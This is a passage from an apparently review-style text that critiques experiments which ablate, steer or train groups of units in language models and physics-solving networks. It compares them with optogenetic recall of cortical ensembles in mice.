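| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

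Removing verb components lowered accuracy on word translation about as much as on other verb prompts, and it also lowered accuracy on country facts by 27 percentage points. One reason may be that Deng and colleagues used the verb components from each individual prompt, whereas for the other two tasks they kept only features that recurred across prompts. They treated verbs differently because this made steering work better.

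Co-activation supplied only the candidates for these components, and Deng and colleagues chose among them by hand. For countries, they removed each component, looked at how the answers changed, and kept the components with the clearest effects. For the other tasks, they merged several components that seemed relevant and had large effects. Automatic descriptions of the features were too unreliable to use instead. For example, none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

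The new question format makes this selection less circular, but the countries, words and verbs were the same as before. Deng and colleagues propose an automatic rule for future work that would keep the most influential components recurring in every prompt about a concept. This rule would remove the human judgement but would still select components by their effects.

The filter in step 3 also limits what the method can find. In preliminary experiments, removing frequently firing features made the model's text incoherent, so the filter discards some features that the model depends on. The choice of dictionary matters too. With transcoders instead of SAEs, steering between translations succeeded only about 27% of the time.

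### Damage to one task or to all of them

If removing a group ruins performance on every task, we learn that the network depends on the group but not what the group does. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, found groups whose removal did a lot of damage. They applied ICA to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, using texts from news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. They kept the units with large weights in each of ten components and called each set a functional network.

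The units here are the coordinates of each MLP block's output, not the neurons inside the block. GPT-2 has 768 of these coordinates in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 in total. Each coordinate mixes the activity of many neurons, so a group of coordinates is not a group of neurons in the usual sense.

The table shows results for versions of GPT-2 trained on each task. The ten networks together contain less than 2% of the units.

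| Task | Nothing removed | Random 15% removed | Ten networks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Positive or negative review | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Whether a text answers a question | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The activity of the removed units might explain the damage, though their number clearly doesn't. By their description, Liu and colleagues subtract each unit's average activity but don't scale the units to equal variance, so units whose activity varies a lot can get large weights even if they have no special relation to one another. Zheng and colleagues found that removing a well-chosen 1% of a model's coordinates can severely damage it, so removing a random 15% is too weak a comparison. A better one would be to remove equally active units from outside the networks.

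The networks also differed greatly in importance. For news topics, removing one network of 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5%, but removing another with 72 units left it at 84.7%. Six of the ten networks changed accuracy by less than three percentage points when removed alone. They may matter for other tasks, but the ICA result did not show which networks mattered for this one.

In the two larger models, removing all ten networks lowered scores on most tasks to zero or nearly zero. Qwen's accuracy on reviews fell from 84.4% to 0%. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would be right about half the time, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. This damage is general, perhaps because zeroing these units put the model into an abnormal state.

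Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only units from the networks. When they used 512 components instead of ten, keeping 1,606 of GPT-2's 9,216 units was enough to preserve its full accuracy on news topics. This shows that the task needs only a small part of the MLP output. To show that ICA is a good way to find that part, we would need to compare this accuracy with the accuracy from keeping the 1,606 most active units.

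The evidence that the networks recur is also modest. Liu and colleagues counted two networks as similar if their Jaccard index exceeded 0.2, which two networks of 30 units do if they share at least 11. Even so, five of the ten networks in ChatGLM had no match when the researchers analysed new texts one at a time. The researchers think larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components may be too few for such models.

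Han and colleagues found a much more specific effect. They had estimated which neurons most affect the answers in each of 46 tasks. They then changed the activity of the neurons selected for one task while the model did a different task, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. For a prompt such as 86 + 15, they gave the neurons the activities they have for 86 + 16, so each neuron had a value that it has for a very similar input.

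| Neurons selected for | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

On average, the loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of about 19%. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, which may explain part of their large effect. The effect for social reasoning is much weaker, but still four times as large within the domain as outside it.

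This design meets most of the standards for a convincing test. Neurons from another domain are a better comparison than random ones, because they are equal in number and matter for some task. The neurons were also identified using a different task from the one used to test them. Replacing the activities with averages or zeros gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the pattern. As expected, models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason, while models without the physical reasoning neurons wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

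But Han and colleagues started from tasks rather than from joint activity, so their results don't show that a co-activation method would find these neurons. Yu and colleagues used joint activity across all layers to find their modules, which would be good candidates for the same test.

### Training part of a network

Another way to intervene is to train only one group and see whether the network learns better. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tried this with three models from the Llama family. Their units are whole weight matrices, such as those in an attention or MLP block.

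They grouped these matrices by the skills the matrices seemed to support. They had ChatGPT list the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice data sets. Then they pruned the model separately for each data set, removing the weights that mattered least, and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They linked two matrices strongly if both mattered for data sets that required the same skills. The Louvain algorithm divided the resulting graph into communities.

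Bhandari and colleagues then trained either the community linked to a set of skills, a random set of matrices of the same size, or all matrices. Training the community changed the weights most but did not clearly improve accuracy over training the random set. Training all matrices worked best. They conclude that these models learn in a distributed way and that researchers shouldn't rely on such communities to decide what to train.

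This is useful practical advice, but only weak evidence against functional groups. Training can build a skill in parts of the network that did not support it before, so the experiment shows where a model can learn a skill but not which parts it already uses for it. Ablating the communities would test the latter. The result is also little evidence about co-activation, because the communities were formed without it. The groups also depend on ChatGPT's judgement of which skills a question requires.

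### Stable effects from unstable atoms

SAEs with different seeds often learn different atoms, but interventions on those atoms might still have similar effects. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a case of this in networks that solve physical equations, such as those for heat or waves. For each of six problems, they trained three networks with five hidden layers of 128 units, then trained three 512-feature SAEs on each network's last hidden layer. After one-to-one matching, pairs of atoms from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35, and 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7.

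Patil and colleagues removed one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the hidden layer. They measured how concentrated the effect was by finding the smallest share of points in space and time that contained 80% of the change in the output. This share averaged 32% for the SAE features that best matched physical quantities, compared with 59% for both PCA and ICA. They describe this concentration as stable even though the features themselves are not.

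The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The output of these networks is a linear function of the last hidden layer. If a feature has activation z at some point and its atom is d, removing it changes the output there by

Δu = z · (W_out d),

where W_out contains the output weights. The part in brackets is the same everywhere, so the map of the effect is just the map of the feature's activation, multiplied by a constant. A feature that is active at 10% of the points can't affect more than 10% of them. SAE training favours features that are rarely active, so we should expect more concentrated effects than with PCA or ICA. A sparse dictionary without a ReLU had even more concentrated effects than the SAE on three of the six problems.

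The comparison with control features also doesn't support the claim. For each feature that matched a physical quantity, Patil and colleagues selected ten controls with similar average activity. By their own definition, the features that matched physical quantities had less concentrated effects than the controls on four of the six problems.

The two parts of the stability claim also rest on different comparisons. The atoms differ between SAEs trained on the same network, but Patil and colleagues assess the stability of localisation between separately trained networks. They state that it varied by less than 0.05 on four problems. Their main results give spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, though these also include differences between physical quantities. A direct test would measure the effects separately for each SAE on the same network and check whether they occur in the same places. Finding an equally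 small share of points for each SAE would not be enough, since the same sparsity penalty could produce similar shares with entirely different features.

ReLU activations can't be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes at least two features. In one result that does concern groups, a single feature explained 42% of the variation in a physical quantity on average, and adding the feature with the most negative correlation raised this to 51%. Two such features may rarely be active at the same point, so a co-activation graph could easily miss the pair.

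### Recalling ensembles in mice

Neuroscientists can intervene on chosen neurons with optogenetics, in which neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and fire when light reaches them. Holographic optogenetics shapes a laser beam to reach many individual cells at once. *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019) used this method to test whether an ensemble in the visual cortex affects a mouse's behavior.

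The mice learned to lick for water when they saw moving stripes in one orientation, the "Go" signal, and not to lick when the stripes were at a right angle to that orientation. Their score, the share of Go trials with a lick minus the share of other trials with a lick, rose from 31% on the first day to 97% in trained mice.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues recorded the neurons by calcium imaging and looked for groups of similar frames, each about 200 milliseconds long. The Go signal activated an ensemble of about 14 neurons in 88% of presentations. The ensemble became active within half a second, well before the mice started to lick. The researchers then used a statistical model of the connections between neurons, which also included the visual signal, to identify the neurons that best represented the ensemble. They hypothesized that activating these few neurons would activate the rest, which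 neuroscientists call pattern completion.

Activating just two of these neurons reactivated the ensemble and improved the mice's performance when the stripes were faint. Activating neurons that were not selective for either signal disrupted the ensemble and worsened performance. The second result came from trials with high-contrast stripes, where performance could fall further, so the gain and the loss are not directly comparable.

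In the most striking test, the mice saw no stripes. Activating two neurons could still make them lick, provided the whole ensemble became active. This is good evidence that the ensemble matters and not only the two neurons, since the stimulation was the same whether or not the ensemble responded. It isn't conclusive, because alertness might make both the ensemble's response and licking more likely. The ensemble was also active when mice licked in response to the wrong stripes.

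Joint activity can form the connections that make such recall possible, as Hebb proposed. In *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016) repeatedly activated a set of neurons in awake mice. The neurons later became active together without stimulation, and activating a single cell could recall the set. They were still active together on consecutive days.

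Other experiments use neurons chosen by what they respond to. In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues selected ensembles of about 30 neurons that preferred either horizontal or vertical stripes. For comparison, they used random ensembles with the same number of neurons and a similar response to the light. Most studies of language models lack this kind of matched control.

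In four untrained mice, activating an ensemble also activated other neurons, more often those that preferred the same orientation than those that preferred the opposite one. Marshel and colleagues left out neurons close to the targets because the laser might have activated them directly. In trained mice, activating the ensembles produced the correct choice between the two orientations without any visual signal. Smaller ensembles in a deeper layer of the cortex worked as well as larger ones nearer the surface.

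A mouse might respond simply because it notices the stimulation. Activating around a dozen cells is enough for a mouse to notice, according to the review *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*. But this cannot explain how mice told two ensembles apart, since both kinds of trial involved stimulation. Karl Deisseroth, who led the work with Marshel, asked in Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice* (2019) why random activity doesn't constantly cause hallucinations if about 20 neurons are enough to create a perception.

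*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that activating similar neurons with a laser can either activate or suppress other neurons with the same preference, depending on how many neurons the laser activates. A steering experiment that uses only one group size could therefore be misleading about the group's effects.

This recall has no direct equivalent within one MLP block of a language model, because the block's neurons are not connected to one another, so raising the activity of two leaves the others unchanged for that token. Recall could still happen across layers. Deng and colleagues found that most of their country components begin in the first layer and that some continue through nearly all the others, but they amplified every feature in a component at once. Amplifying only the earliest features and checking whether the later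 ones become active would be closer to the experiments in mice. This test would show whether the component is a connected system or only a set of features that respond to the same word.
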